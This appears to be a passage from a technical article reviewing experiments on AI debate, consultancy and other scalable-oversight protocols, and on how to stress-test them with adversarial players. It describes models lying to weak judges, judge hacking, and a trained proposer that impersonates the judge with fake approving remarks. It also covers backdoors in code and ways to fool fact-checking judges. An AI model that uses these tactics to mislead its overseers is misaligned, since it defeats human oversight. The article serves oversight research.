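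In June 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added mathematics problems in an updated post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, and found gains in five of eight comparisons. With one pair of Qwen models, the judge's recall, meaning the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of this gap may exist because critics go wrong on harder problems. But Elasky and colleagues think the judges were probably deferring to the critic much of the time, despite instructions to check the solution themselves. If so, the critic's honest mistakes were enough to mislead them, and a critic trying to deceive them could do so more often.

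Reporting *macro-F1*, as Elasky and colleagues did, is another way to keep a trusting judge from looking good. This measure scores the judge separately on right and wrong solutions and averages the two scores. Claude Opus 4.5, judging consultancies by Opus 4.6, accepted every solution. Its accuracy was 60.8%, because 60.8% of the solutions were right, but its macro-F1 was only 0.378 out of 1.

A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments replied that macro-F1 could favour debate merely because debate judges reject more answers. Elasky and colleagues then calculated *balanced accuracy*, the average of accuracy on right solutions and accuracy on wrong ones. This is the same even-split average as before, here calculated from answers that the model chose. In the five comparisons where debate had helped, it still raised balanced accuracy by between 5.8 and 14.3 percentage points.

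The same commenter objected that a critic who is free to agree isn't an adversary, and that the setup sounded like "a scaffolded grader". The commenter argued that the adversarial setting is the one that needs testing for scalable oversight. The objection is right about worst-case performance. The experiment shows that a second opinion can help a judge catch ordinary errors, but neither player was trying to hide one.

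### Scoring the incentive to lie

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues proposed a measure that doesn't depend on how often the model lies. Let p(true) be the probability that the judge gives to the agent's answer when the agent argues for the true one, and let p(false) be the same probability when the agent argues for the false one. These come from separate runs, so they needn't add up to 1. The *agent score difference* is:

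log p(true) − log p(false)

If the judge believes a truthful agent with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logarithms of those probabilities is about 0.29. A positive figure means the agent does better by telling the truth. In the earlier example, the judge believes truthful consultants 90% of the time and liars 60% of the time, which gives about 0.41. The figure is the same whether the consultant misleads in half the sessions or in one out of twenty.

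In a debate between two copies of the same model that speak simultaneously, the transcript is the same whichever copy counts as the agent. The two probabilities therefore add up to 1, and the measure depends only on how strongly the judge believes the true answer. Researchers can then compare debate with consultancy, or with a judge working alone, without deciding how often a consultant would lie.

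The researchers tested several protocols on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the agents. To avoid infinite scores when a probability is zero, they used a version of the measure that equals twice the difference between the two probabilities and so has a maximum of 2.

| Protocol | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
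| One argument, no questions from the judge | 1.23 |
| Consultancy | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |

The baseline is the judge working alone, and its score is what an agent would get by endorsing each answer. Debate increased the gap between the two probabilities by only 7 to 9 percentage points over this baseline, on a small set of questions. Consultancy did far worse than the judge alone.

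Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues blame consultancy's low score on the conversation, which they think made the judge easier to manipulate. But the consultants were also the only agents told in their prompt that it did not matter whether their arguments were correct. This permission to argue badly or falsely may explain some of the difference, and a fair comparison would give every liar the same instructions.

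The published scores are averages over questions. Suppose telling the truth raises the agent's score by 0.5 on nine questions and lying raises it by 0.3 on a tenth. The average difference is 0.42 in favour of truth, but an agent that chooses separately on each question will lie on the tenth. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues recommend looking at the lowest differences a protocol produces, since a single piece of vulnerable code could let an AI escape control. They left this worst-case measure for future work. That measure would find questions on which a prompted liar already does well, though a more inventive liar might do well on others.

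### Judges who already hold a view

Judges in the story experiments knew nothing about the story, but people often come to a question with a mistaken belief that a liar can use. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026). They wrote pairs of true and false statements on ten topics in science and technology and recruited 507 people, about half of whom began with the wrong general belief. For example, someone who thinks that supersonic aircraft never existed is likely to accept a false claim that US policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 then defended the true statement, and another defended the false one.

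People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance. The debate result is encouraging, though 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and the debate group had more room to improve because it started 10 points lower. With only about a hundred people in each condition, the 9-point gap between the two groups at the end could also be chance. When groups voted after a debate, with each vote weighted by the voter's confidence, accuracy reached 65.3%.

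Debate did not have a consistent effect on the accuracy of language-model judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Carro and colleagues also instructed a judge, Claude Sonnet 4, to start with either a true or a false general belief. Consultancy lowered its average accuracy only slightly, from 51.5% to 48%. But accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when the judge started with the true belief, and rose from 11% to 21% when it started with the false one. The consultant was changing the judge's mind in both directions, and the changes mostly cancelled out in the average. Experimenters who expect judges to have prior views should therefore separate results by the judge's initial belief as well as by the position the player had to defend.

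The debaters argued for statements that the researchers had written in advance. Carro and colleagues say their results therefore reflect average-case robustness, not the worst case over all the claims an adversary could make. A liar who could choose its own claim might pick one that better fitted the judge's mistaken belief.

### When a little checking helps the liar

One small experiment found that letting the judge check facts can make a dishonest debater more likely to win. An independent researcher wrote 106 questions about three fictional worlds. Two copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model read the description of each world and debated the questions, with one copy defending a wrong answer. The judge hadn't read the description but could ask another model a limited number of yes-or-no questions about it. Each percentage below is the share of 318 debates that the dishonest debater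 won.

| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% |

With 20 checks, the larger judge made no mistakes in a sample of 39 debates.

In about 60% of the larger judge's new errors, it had checked something the honest debater said and received a misleading answer. It once asked whether the text stated that a penalty had been paid "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but didn't mention whether it was disputed, so the right reply was "not addressed". The checking model replied "no", which made the honest debater look unreliable. The smaller judge's errors usually came from confirming a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then trusting the rest of that debater's case.

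Better fact-checking would prevent many of the larger judge's errors. The smaller judge's errors are more worrying, because a liar could cause them deliberately by filling its case with true statements that are easy to check. No one told these debaters to do that. A tester who measured the protocol without checks and then added them as a safeguard would have put the failure rate at 1.9% when it was actually several times higher. Any change to the rules, even one that looks like an improvement, calls for a new test.

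### Agreement as an alternative to debate

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, by Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), proposes removing the player assigned to lie. Two models answer an expert-level exam question, and the protocol starts if they disagree. Over at most five turns, each model looks for the *crux*, the specific point on which the disagreement depends, and then either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. A weaker judge reads the discussion and gives the final answer.

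The comparison used 620 questions on which two models had disagreed and one had been right. The wrong answers were therefore real mistakes, although each model had to keep defending its original answer in the debate version.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always taking the stronger model's answer | 64.6% |

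Debate did worse than double consultancy, so on average the debaters' replies to each other hurt these weak judges more than they helped. Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 conditions, but it did slightly worse than always taking the answer of the stronger model in each pair. A user without an answer key might not know which model is stronger. With more capable judges, disagreement resolution no longer had an advantage over debate.

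The judge had very little effect on these results. The two models agreed on at least 96% of the questions, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on. This is close to OpenTrust, the protocol in which the judge believes whatever the AI says. When both models settle on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an *agreement trap*, the judge almost never corrects it.

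Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are not fundamentally dishonest, and write that debate and disagreement resolution would be "similarly vulnerable" if they were. They didn't test this, and there is reason to think disagreement resolution would be more vulnerable. A dishonest model could refuse to change its answer while the honest model followed its instructions and kept an open mind. Even when no model was trying to deceive it, GPT-4o switched from the right answer to the wrong one in 36% of its recorded moves. Once the honest model has switched, the judge sees an agreement and accepts it. In debate, the honest model has to keep objecting, so the judge at least hears that something may be wrong.

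### Averages over liars and worst cases

None of these experiments measured worst-case performance, meaning the lowest performance that any policy or argument could cause. Most averaged over players who were told to lie, and two averaged over mistakes that models made on their own.

| Experiment | Who defended wrong answers | What the main results average over |
|---|---|---|
| Ought | Staff members | 25 false claims, with true claims reported separately |
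| Michael and colleagues | People and GPT-4, as instructed | Questions and liars |
| Khan and colleagues | Models, as instructed | Questions, with the most persuasive of 16 attempts at each argument |
| Kenton and colleagues | Models, as instructed; in the open versions, the first player by mistake | Questions within each type of task |
| Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues | Models, as instructed | Questions |
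| Elasky and colleagues | Proposers, by mistake | Right and wrong solutions, with equal weight |
| Carro and colleagues | Models, as instructed | Statements and judges |
| Fact-checking with fictional worlds | A model, as instructed | Questions |
| Jiang and colleagues | Models, by mistake | Questions on which two models disagreed |

Reporting dishonest sessions separately gives the minimum accuracy over only two policies, arguing for the truth and arguing for the falsehood in whatever way the prompt happens to produce. As with any search, this sets only an upper limit on worst-case performance. Judges' 60% accuracy with dishonest human consultants doesn't rule out a consultant who would bring it down to 30%.

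A tester can lower that limit without training anything. Some liars are better than others, so the tester can retest the best one on new questions and report accuracy against that liar as well as the mean across all liars. The tester can also let liars see all the questions and choose which ones to lie about.

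## Choosing how hard the adversary optimises

A model told to mislead usually writes only one argument, and others it could have written may be far more convincing. A tester can search harder without training the model by sampling many arguments for the same false answer and keeping the one the judge believes most. The number of samples controls the optimisation pressure, and the tester can plot the protocol's performance against that number.

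### Drawing many outputs and keeping one

This is best-of-N sampling. Running it afresh for every number of draws would be expensive, so Arcadia Alignment generates one pool of N outputs, has the judge score them all, and calculates what a player with n draws would have kept. Number the outputs by score, from rank 1 for the lowest to rank N for the highest. If the player draws with replacement, so that the same output can come up twice, then:

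probability of keeping rank r = (r/N)^n − ((r−1)/N)^n

The term (r/N)^n is the probability that no draw ranks above r. The subtracted term removes the cases in which r itself never came up.

Suppose a proposer has written five answers to a question, listed here from lowest score to highest: wrong (0.1), wrong (0.3), right (0.6), right (0.7) and wrong (0.9). With two draws, the probability of drawing the top answer at least once is 1 − (4/5)², or 36%. The rest of the table is calculated the same way.

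| Draws | Rank 1 (wrong) | Rank 2 (wrong) | Rank 3 (right) | Rank 4 (right) | Rank 5 (wrong) | Average judge score | Proposer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.52 | 40% |
| 2 | 4% | 12% | 20% | 28% | 36% | 0.68 | 48% |
| 5 | under 1% | 1% | 7% | 25% | 67% | 0.82 | 32% |
| 10 | under 1% | under 1% | 1% | 10% | 89% | 0.88 | 11% |

A little selection helps because it removes bad answers that the judge can recognise. Further selection mostly favours the wrong answer the judge rates highest. The judge's average score keeps rising throughout, so someone who saw only the scores would think the answers were improving.

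This proposer keeps whatever scores well, whether true or false, as a model in training would. A test adversary instead needs a pool containing only arguments for answers that the tester knows to be false.

Some researchers draw without replacement. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) does this with pools of 256 outputs. The probability of keeping the output of rank r is then the number of ways to choose n − 1 outputs from the r − 1 ranked below it, divided by the number of ways to choose n outputs from the whole pool. With five draws from the five answers above, the top answer would always win, instead of 67% of the time. With ten draws from a pool of 256, the top output wins 3.9% of the time without replacement and 3.8% with replacement, so the choice of method matters only when n is large compared with the pool.

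Studies usually plot the pressure as log n − (n−1)/n, with natural logarithms. This is an upper limit on the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far selection has moved the outputs from what the model would ordinarily write. The limit is 0 for one draw, 1.4 for ten, 3.6 for a hundred and 8.0 for 8,192. Each further step along this scale takes far more samples than the last.

### A separate setting for each player

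In debate, the proposer and the critic can each have a number of draws. Arcadia Alignment has the judge score every answer together with every critique of it, then works from the inside out:

1. For each answer, rank the critiques with the most damaging at the top, and apply the formula with m draws.
2. Average the judge's scores for that answer, using those probabilities as weights.
3. Rank the answers by these averages, and apply the formula with n draws.
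4. Add up the probabilities of the right answers, which gives proposer accuracy.

Suppose a proposer can give one wrong answer or one right one, and a critic has two possible critiques of each. The critiques leave the wrong answer with a score of 0.8 or 0.4, and the right answer with 0.6 or 0.5. A critic with one draw uses each critique half the time, so the wrong answer averages 0.60 and the right one 0.55. A player with two draws from a pool of two keeps the top item 75% of the time, so against this critic a proposer with two draws gives the wrong answer 75% of the time.

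If the critic also has two draws, it uses the more damaging critique 75% of the time. The wrong answer's average falls to 0.50, while the right answer's falls only to 0.525, so the right answer now ranks first. Proposer accuracy rises from 25% to 75%, although neither player has written anything new.

Strengthening both players equally shows what happens when debaters improve together. To measure how much damage a liar can do in the worst case, a tester has to give the liar more draws and hold the honest player fixed.

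### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, proposed another way to control how hard an agent optimises, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. *When to use quantilization* defines a *q-quantilizer* as an agent that ranks possible actions and takes a random one from the top proportion q of some base distribution. When q is 1, the agent behaves like the base distribution, and as q shrinks, it approaches an agent that always takes the top-ranked action. In the pool of five answers, a quantilizer with q at 0.4 would be equally likely to choose the answer ranked 4 or the one ranked 5.

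Taylor wanted a safer agent, one that avoids extreme actions because they are rare in the base distribution. For someone testing a protocol, q is another way to set how hard the adversary optimises. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* points out that drawing N actions and taking the best is simpler and almost as good.

A 0.1-quantilizer can make any action at most ten times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so its expected loss is at most ten times that of the base distribution, provided that losses are never negative. The same limit holds for the best of ten draws. Let the loss be 1 when the judge accepts a false answer and 0 otherwise. If an ordinary prompted liar fools the judge 2% of the time, a liar that samples from the best tenth of its arguments can fool it at most 20% of the time.

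This gives an upper limit on the damage, which a search does not. But the limit covers only liars who select that hard from that base distribution, and a trained liar could write arguments that the prompted one almost never would. The tester also has to know how often the prompted liar succeeds. If it never succeeds in 1,000 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be about 0.3%, and the limit for the quantilized liar is then 3%. When an agent quantilizes each of several moves separately, the factors multiply. A factor of ten per turn becomes 10,000 over four turns, which makes the limit too loose to be useful here.

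### Best-of-N on code, puzzles and proofs

Arcadia Alignment applied the nested method to 28 questions of three kinds. Some were programming contest problems from LiveCodeBench, and some were ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which ask for the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The rest were theorems from miniF2F to prove in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. They picked questions that Claude Sonnet 4.6, their main debater, solved more than 5% but no more than 60% of the time, so that accuracy could rise or fall.

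For each question, they generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. This produced more than 52,000 outputs per question and cost about $500 per question. The main judge, Qwen3.6-35B, answered only "yes" or "no", and its score was the probability it gave to "yes" divided by the total probability it gave to "yes" and "no".

With no critic, more selection on the programming problems led to judge hacking, and the proposer's accuracy fell as its win rate rose. On the ARC puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Selecting for a weak judge's approval can therefore raise or lower accuracy depending on the task, and it isn't obvious beforehand which will happen.

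Adding a critique reduced judge hacking on the programming problems and the proofs, lowering win rates and raising accuracy. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and the puzzles, but on the Lean proofs it lowered accuracy and raised the win rate. Giving the proposer the last word can evidently help it defend a wrong proof.

Extra rounds also add text, so the researchers ran a comparison in which the proposer had no critic but could think for as long as the longest debate. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but the extra thinking did better on the proofs. The general pattern held with other debaters and judges, and on 30 randomly chosen questions that Sonnet 4.6 sometimes got right.

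Proposer accuracy was almost the same whether the critic used the best of ten critiques or an ordinary one. In the two-answer example above, by contrast, critic selection reversed the result.

Part of the explanation is that even the "unoptimised" critic's result uses the average judge score over all 50 critiques. In a follow-up comment, one of the researchers reported that averaging extra critiques to get a steadier score helped a lot, while selecting the most damaging helped very little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. Much of the apparent benefit of having an opponent may therefore come from asking the judge many times.

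The experiment could also have missed a real effect. With 20 draws from 50 solutions, the top three solutions receive 71% of the probability, so the accuracy for a question depends mostly on whether those three are right. Accuracy was also sometimes already near its maximum. Arcadia Alignment regards the question as open. Whether a critic needs training is a separate question.

Critic selection raised accuracy on five of the ten programming problems, which the researchers attribute to stronger critiques identifying inputs that make the program fail. On one problem, even the strongest critiques identified no such input, and selection lowered accuracy.

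One of their published examples suggests a less flattering explanation, that selecting for a low judge score favours critiques that confidently announce a counterexample, whether or not the arithmetic is right. The problem asks how many steps a random walk takes, on average, to visit every point of a tree, and the proposer had guessed a formula that fitted the sample case. In a weak critique, the critic tried several small trees, found no error, and left the judge's score at 0.59. In a stronger one, the critic tried a tree with two branches of one step each and declared that the formula gives 6 but the answer is 4, and the judge's score fell to zero. The answer is 5, so both the formula and the critic's correction are wrong.

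Best-of-N takes less compute than training, and some evidence suggests it is a fair substitute. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that the score being optimised and the true score were related in a similar way under best-of-N and reinforcement learning. But that work had one player and no critic. Best-of-N also selects separately on each question, so it can't show a model learning a trick on one question and using it on all the others. Arcadia Alignment notes that training might select for such tricks.

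### Exhaustive search on images

Language models can write far too many arguments for anyone to try them all. A 2026 experiment with images avoided this problem by limiting the players' moves. It updated the 2018 experiment in which players revealed pixels to a judge. Each image had 36 cells, and the judge, a small neural network, saw only four of them. A computer can check all 58,905 ways to choose four cells.

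The experimenters first trained the judge to recognise images from four random cells, then froze it. In consultancy, an agent named a class, such as "seven" or "sandal", and showed the four cells that made the judge most confident in that class. In debate under the attack-only rule, a critic chose two of the four cells to lower that confidence.

The experimenters used quantilizers to vary the players' strength. At full strength, each player took its best move. At zero strength, the cells were random, and the agent named the class with the highest average score over all 58,905 sets of cells. Averaging the judge's scores in this way makes the weakest setting quite a good classifier. The table shows how often the agent named the right class. In the altered versions, the experimenters removed the simple statistical differences between classes.

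| Images | Zero strength | Consultancy, full strength | Four-turn debate, full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Digits, altered | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Clothing | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| Clothing, altered | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| Colour photos | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| Colour photos, altered | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

As the consultant grew stronger, accuracy with consultancy fell by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points, because the consultant found rare sets of cells on which the judge was confidently wrong. Accuracy with debate stayed roughly flat. Taken alone, those two columns are strong evidence for debate.

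The zero-strength column weakens it, because even at its best setting for each set of images, debate beat zero strength by at most 2.9 points, and by less than one point on four of the six sets. The critic kept the agent away from the judge's blind spots but added little to what averaging achieved. Averaging works unusually well here, though, because random cells of a digit usually give some evidence of which digit it is, while random sentences from a book would rarely answer a particular question about it.

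The experimenters then trained judges on the evidence that the players selected, and most of debate's advantage disappeared. When the judge could see the class the agent had named, consultancy reached 94.4% on digits, and no version of debate did better. On the altered clothing images, consultancy reached 75.5% and the best version of debate 76.2%. Consultancy with the frozen judge had reached only 50.6% on those images, though the comparison is rough because the trained judges had a different design and their opponents searched only 1,296 sets of cells. Still, debate probably helped mainly because the frozen judge hadn't been trained on selected evidence.

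The trained judges mostly accepted the agent's claims. This was reasonable because they had learned to catch enough lies that the agent usually did better by telling the truth. Nobody can train human judges on thousands of such games with the correct answers provided, so people may resemble the frozen judge more than the trained one.

### Raising the reward for deception

All these players searched for a high score and did harm only when the judge's errors happened to reward it. In a 2025 study based on the party game Codenames, harm was part of the player's goal. The player sees six good words and four bad ones and gives a one-word clue. A program then guesses words in order of similarity to the clue and stops at the first bad word. The player's true score is the number of good words guessed.

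The overseer was another program with deliberate flaws. A "lazy" overseer skipped two good words, a "negligent" one ignored two bad words, and a "biased" one halved the similarity of two bad words to the clue. The researchers trained Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters to give clues, using the overseer's score as the reward. They then also rewarded the model for any gap between this score and that of an overseer without flaws.

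When the overseer worked alone and ignored just one bad word, an incentive of 0.375 lowered the true score by about 0.65 but the overseer's own score by only 0.05, which the overseer would hardly have noticed. Consultancy, in which the model names the words its clue is aimed at, was harder to exploit. Lowering the true score by about 0.3 took an incentive of 0.75 and an overseer that ignored two bad words.

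In a third protocol, a critic named bad words that the program would guess too early. The table shows true scores. The table's last column comes from a search that tried eight random clues and kept the one with the highest reward.

| Protocol | Overseer's flaw | Trained model, no incentive | Trained model, incentive of 0.75 | Best of eight clues, incentive of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer alone | Negligent | 2.78 | 1.73 | 1.12 |
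| Consultancy | Negligent | 2.70 | 2.35 | 1.09 |
| Critic | Negligent | 2.95 | 2.87 | 3.07 |
| Critic | Biased | 2.60 | 2.40 | 1.16 |

The critic fully made up for the overseer's negligence by pointing out the bad words it had ignored, but could not correct its bias, because the overseer still misjudged the words the critic pointed out. The adversary exposed the flaw that the protocol had not fixed, and increasing the incentive had little effect where the protocol had removed the flaw. By the same logic, a critic can help a human judge who overlooks evidence, but not one who sees it and draws the wrong conclusion.

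The last two columns show how misleading a weak adversary can be. Going by the trained model's results, consultancy loses little under a strong incentive, but in a search over only eight clues, the same incentive roughly halved the true score, from 2.16 to 1.09. The researchers suspect that the search exploited random noise in the similarity program, and say their training runs had not fully converged.

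The lazy overseer underestimated good clues, so the model had nothing to exploit. The incentive instead pushed the model towards worse clues that the overseer could score correctly. The overseer's accuracy rose from 49% to 66%, while the true score fell from 3.06 to 2.71. A reader of the study suggested that the adversary should minimise the true score while keeping the overseer's score above a set level. That is closer to what a test adversary should do, because the adversary would then search directly for bad work that still passes.

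### Using more capable players

A tester can also strengthen a player by using a better model. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) did this for debate and three other games in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They measured each model's general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, and gave each model separate ratings as a judge and as a debater. All the ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which a player rated 400 points above another should win ten games out of eleven.

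In debate, the judges' ratings rose with general ability on three of four sets of 20 questions, while the debaters' ratings stayed flat. On the fourth set, both were mostly flat. Engels and colleagues call the result promising for oversight, because judges seem to benefit from being more capable, while persuasive debaters do not seem to gain at the judge's expense.

But the same model played both debaters, so a more capable model improved the honest side as well as the dishonest one. The two improvements could have cancelled out, producing a flat line. The flat line therefore doesn't show that a more capable liar would fail against an unchanged honest opponent, which is what a worst-case test has to measure.

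Engels and colleagues also estimated how often weaker models could successfully oversee a model rated 400 points higher, if necessary through a chain of intermediate models. They put the success rate at 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other games. The higher rate doesn't show that debate is much safer, because a judge who tosses a coin is right 50% of the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. The debate estimate also goes beyond the data, because the ratings of the models used in debate spanned only 274 points.

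Their game with hidden backdoors in computer code shows another difficulty with using capability as a measure of adversarial strength. More capable models won more often as attackers, but among backdoors that worked, theirs were no less likely to be detected. The stronger attackers were better at programming the backdoors but apparently no better at hiding them. Substituting a better model changes many abilities at once, so a tester may attribute the extra wins to the wrong one.

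### How to read a curve of performance against pressure

A useful plot shows both the judge's score and performance against the correct answers as selection pressure increases. If both rise, selection is finding better work. If the judge's score rises while performance falls, the player is hacking the judge, and the pressure at which performance peaks is roughly as far as a developer should push. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four possible shapes for true performance under best-of-N: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, and immediate decline.

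They state as a theorem that the curve can change direction at most once, but this is true only if the share of right answers also changes direction at most once as the judge's score increases. Without that condition, a tester who has seen one change can't safely stop. Take a pool of 20 answers in which, from the lowest score to the highest, ten are right, eight are wrong, one is right and one is wrong. By the formula, accuracy falls from 55% with one draw to 21% with five, recovers to 26% with thirteen, and then declines towards zero. A tester who stopped at thirteen draws would wrongly conclude that accuracy had already passed its lowest point.

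The turning point also depends on the judge. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) drew up to 8,192 responses per prompt and selected among them with reward models, which are trained to predict people's preferences. They varied the training data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. With more data, the highest true performance that selection could reach rose slowly, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Their theory also implies that with a better-trained reward model, more optimisation is possible before performance falls. A curve measured with one judge therefore may not hold for another.

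Flat curves are the hardest to interpret, because they look like evidence that the protocol's performance has reached its floor. Engels and colleagues model performance at a task as flat until a player is capable enough to attempt it, and only then starting to rise. An adversary below that threshold would produce a flat curve even against a very weak protocol. In the image experiment, the judge's accuracy in consultancy rose with the consultant's strength on five of the six sets of images, and started to fall only 78% to 95% of the way to full strength. On those sets, a test of only the first three quarters of the range would have shown that stronger consultants made the judge more accurate.

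A best-of-N curve can also flatten because the pool has no stronger arguments left to find. Suppose a model would write a highly effective argument once in every hundred attempts. A pool of 50 arguments has a 61% chance of not containing it, in which case drawing more from that pool won't help. If the model would write it once in 10,000 attempts, a tester would need about 30,000 fresh arguments to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, whereas training could teach a model to write it every time.

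## Training a model against an adversary

Unlike selecting among a model's outputs, training changes the model, so a trick that persuades the judge on one question can spread to the model's answers on all the others.

### The training loop

In the 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, one model played both the proposer and the critic, with a different prompt for each role. Each round had five steps:

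1. The proposer reads a question, reasons in private and writes a solution.
2. The critic reads the question and the solution, reasons in private and writes a critique.
3. The judge, a weaker model that never changes, reads all three texts and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The proposer's reward is r, the share of votes that accept the answer. The critic's reward is 1 − r.
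5. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that responses with higher rewards become more likely.

To compare responses, the system picks one turn at random, keeps everything before it fixed, and samples several alternatives for that turn. Suppose four critiques of the same solution result in r values of 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. The fourth critique gives the critic the highest reward, 0.75, so the model learns to write more critiques like it. In other rounds, the system samples several solutions instead, and the critic replies once to each.

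The loop never uses the correct answers, and at deployment the developer keeps only the proposer's first answer.

### An early result with assigned sides

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports the first experiment to improve a judge's accuracy by training a model to debate. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model debated copies of itself on story questions from earlier debate experiments, and training favoured whichever of two alternative speeches did better with the judge.

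The trained model won 67% of debates against an average opponent, up from 31%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. When Arnesen and colleagues trained consultants the same way, the consultants became more persuasive but the judge became no more accurate. Debaters nearly doubled the number of words they quoted from the story, while consultants quoted less, and by the end, 98% of the quoted material in the consultants' second speeches had already appeared in their first. The debaters' gains also carried over to a different judge much more reliably than the consultants' did, which suggests that the consultants had partly learned the quirks of one judge.

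But the debaters' replies to each other seemed to matter little. Judges were right 77% of the time with debate and 75% with double consultancy, which has no replies. Debates with one turn did as well as those with two. The experimenters also assigned the answers, so training could not teach the proposer to choose better ones.

### The Google DeepMind experiment

Kenton and colleagues let the proposer choose. They used competition mathematics problems at roughly the level of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination and held back half of them for validation. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the validation problems itself. The proposer's accuracy started slightly below that and soon exceeded it.

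The experiment compared debate with two other ways of rewarding the same model. The baseline had no critic, so the judge read only the solution. The other run rewarded the model using the correct answers instead of a judge, to estimate the highest accuracy the training could reach.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after reading a critique | 74.7% |
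| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling. That percentage is uncertain because it is a ratio of two small differences, 2.1 and 4.7 points, and the ceiling comes from a single run. The baseline had three runs and debate had four, with different word limits and prompts. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was higher, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

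With a critic, accuracy levelled off and stayed near its peak, whereas without one it peaked early and then fell while the judge's scores kept rising. The experimenters could find each run's peak because they had the correct answers, but a developer without them would not know when to stop training. Keeping accuracy near its peak therefore matters more to that developer than the two extra points.

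Kenton and colleagues measured the judge with the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 76 of those and 19 of the 20 wrong ones. It is correct 77% of the time, but its coefficient is 0 because it accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, 95%. In the experiment, the coefficient declined steadily in the baseline and stayed stable for much longer with debate.

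Debate gave better results but took more steps to reach its peak, because it needed a learning rate four times lower to keep training stable and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions.

### What a proposer learns without an opponent

By 30% of the way through training, the baseline proposer was impersonating the judge in about 90% of its solutions, and by 60% it was doing so in almost all of them. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

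One solution from late in training answered a problem about a secretary who always types the top letter on a pile. The boss adds letters 1 to 9 to the pile in order during the day, and letter 8 has been typed before lunch. The task is to count the possible orders in which the remaining letters are typed in the afternoon. Any of letters 1 to 7 may still be on the pile. The proposer assumed that letter 9 is always typed first after lunch, which gives one order for each possible pile, or 2⁷ = 128. But letter 9 may have been typed before lunch or may arrive at any point in the afternoon, so a pile of k letters allows k + 2 orders, and the correct total is 704. The judge accepted the solution, which repeatedly went over the faulty argument, called it an "easy win" and included approving remarks written in the judge's name.

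This kind of judge hacking spreads easily from one problem to another, because a comment that impersonates the judge can work on any problem, while a method for counting piles of letters helps with only a few. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the data, the judge's scores for training problems rose faster but accuracy on validation problems was worse. They suggest that learning to convince a judge generalises more easily than learning mathematics. If so, even a few hackable training problems could teach a model to hack the judge on many others.

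A more accurate judge helps prevent a model from learning to exploit the judge's errors. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and science questions, with a language model checking each answer against a list of criteria. A stronger panel then checked the same answers. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the reward rose sharply while the panel's scores improved much less and levelled off. With a judge that agreed with the panel 92% of the time, the reward and the panel's scores rose together. The panel still rejected 15–21% of the medical criteria and 19–28% of the science criteria that this judge newly credited during training. Those shares didn't grow, so many of the rejections may reflect ordinary disagreement rather than a model getting better at exploiting the judge.

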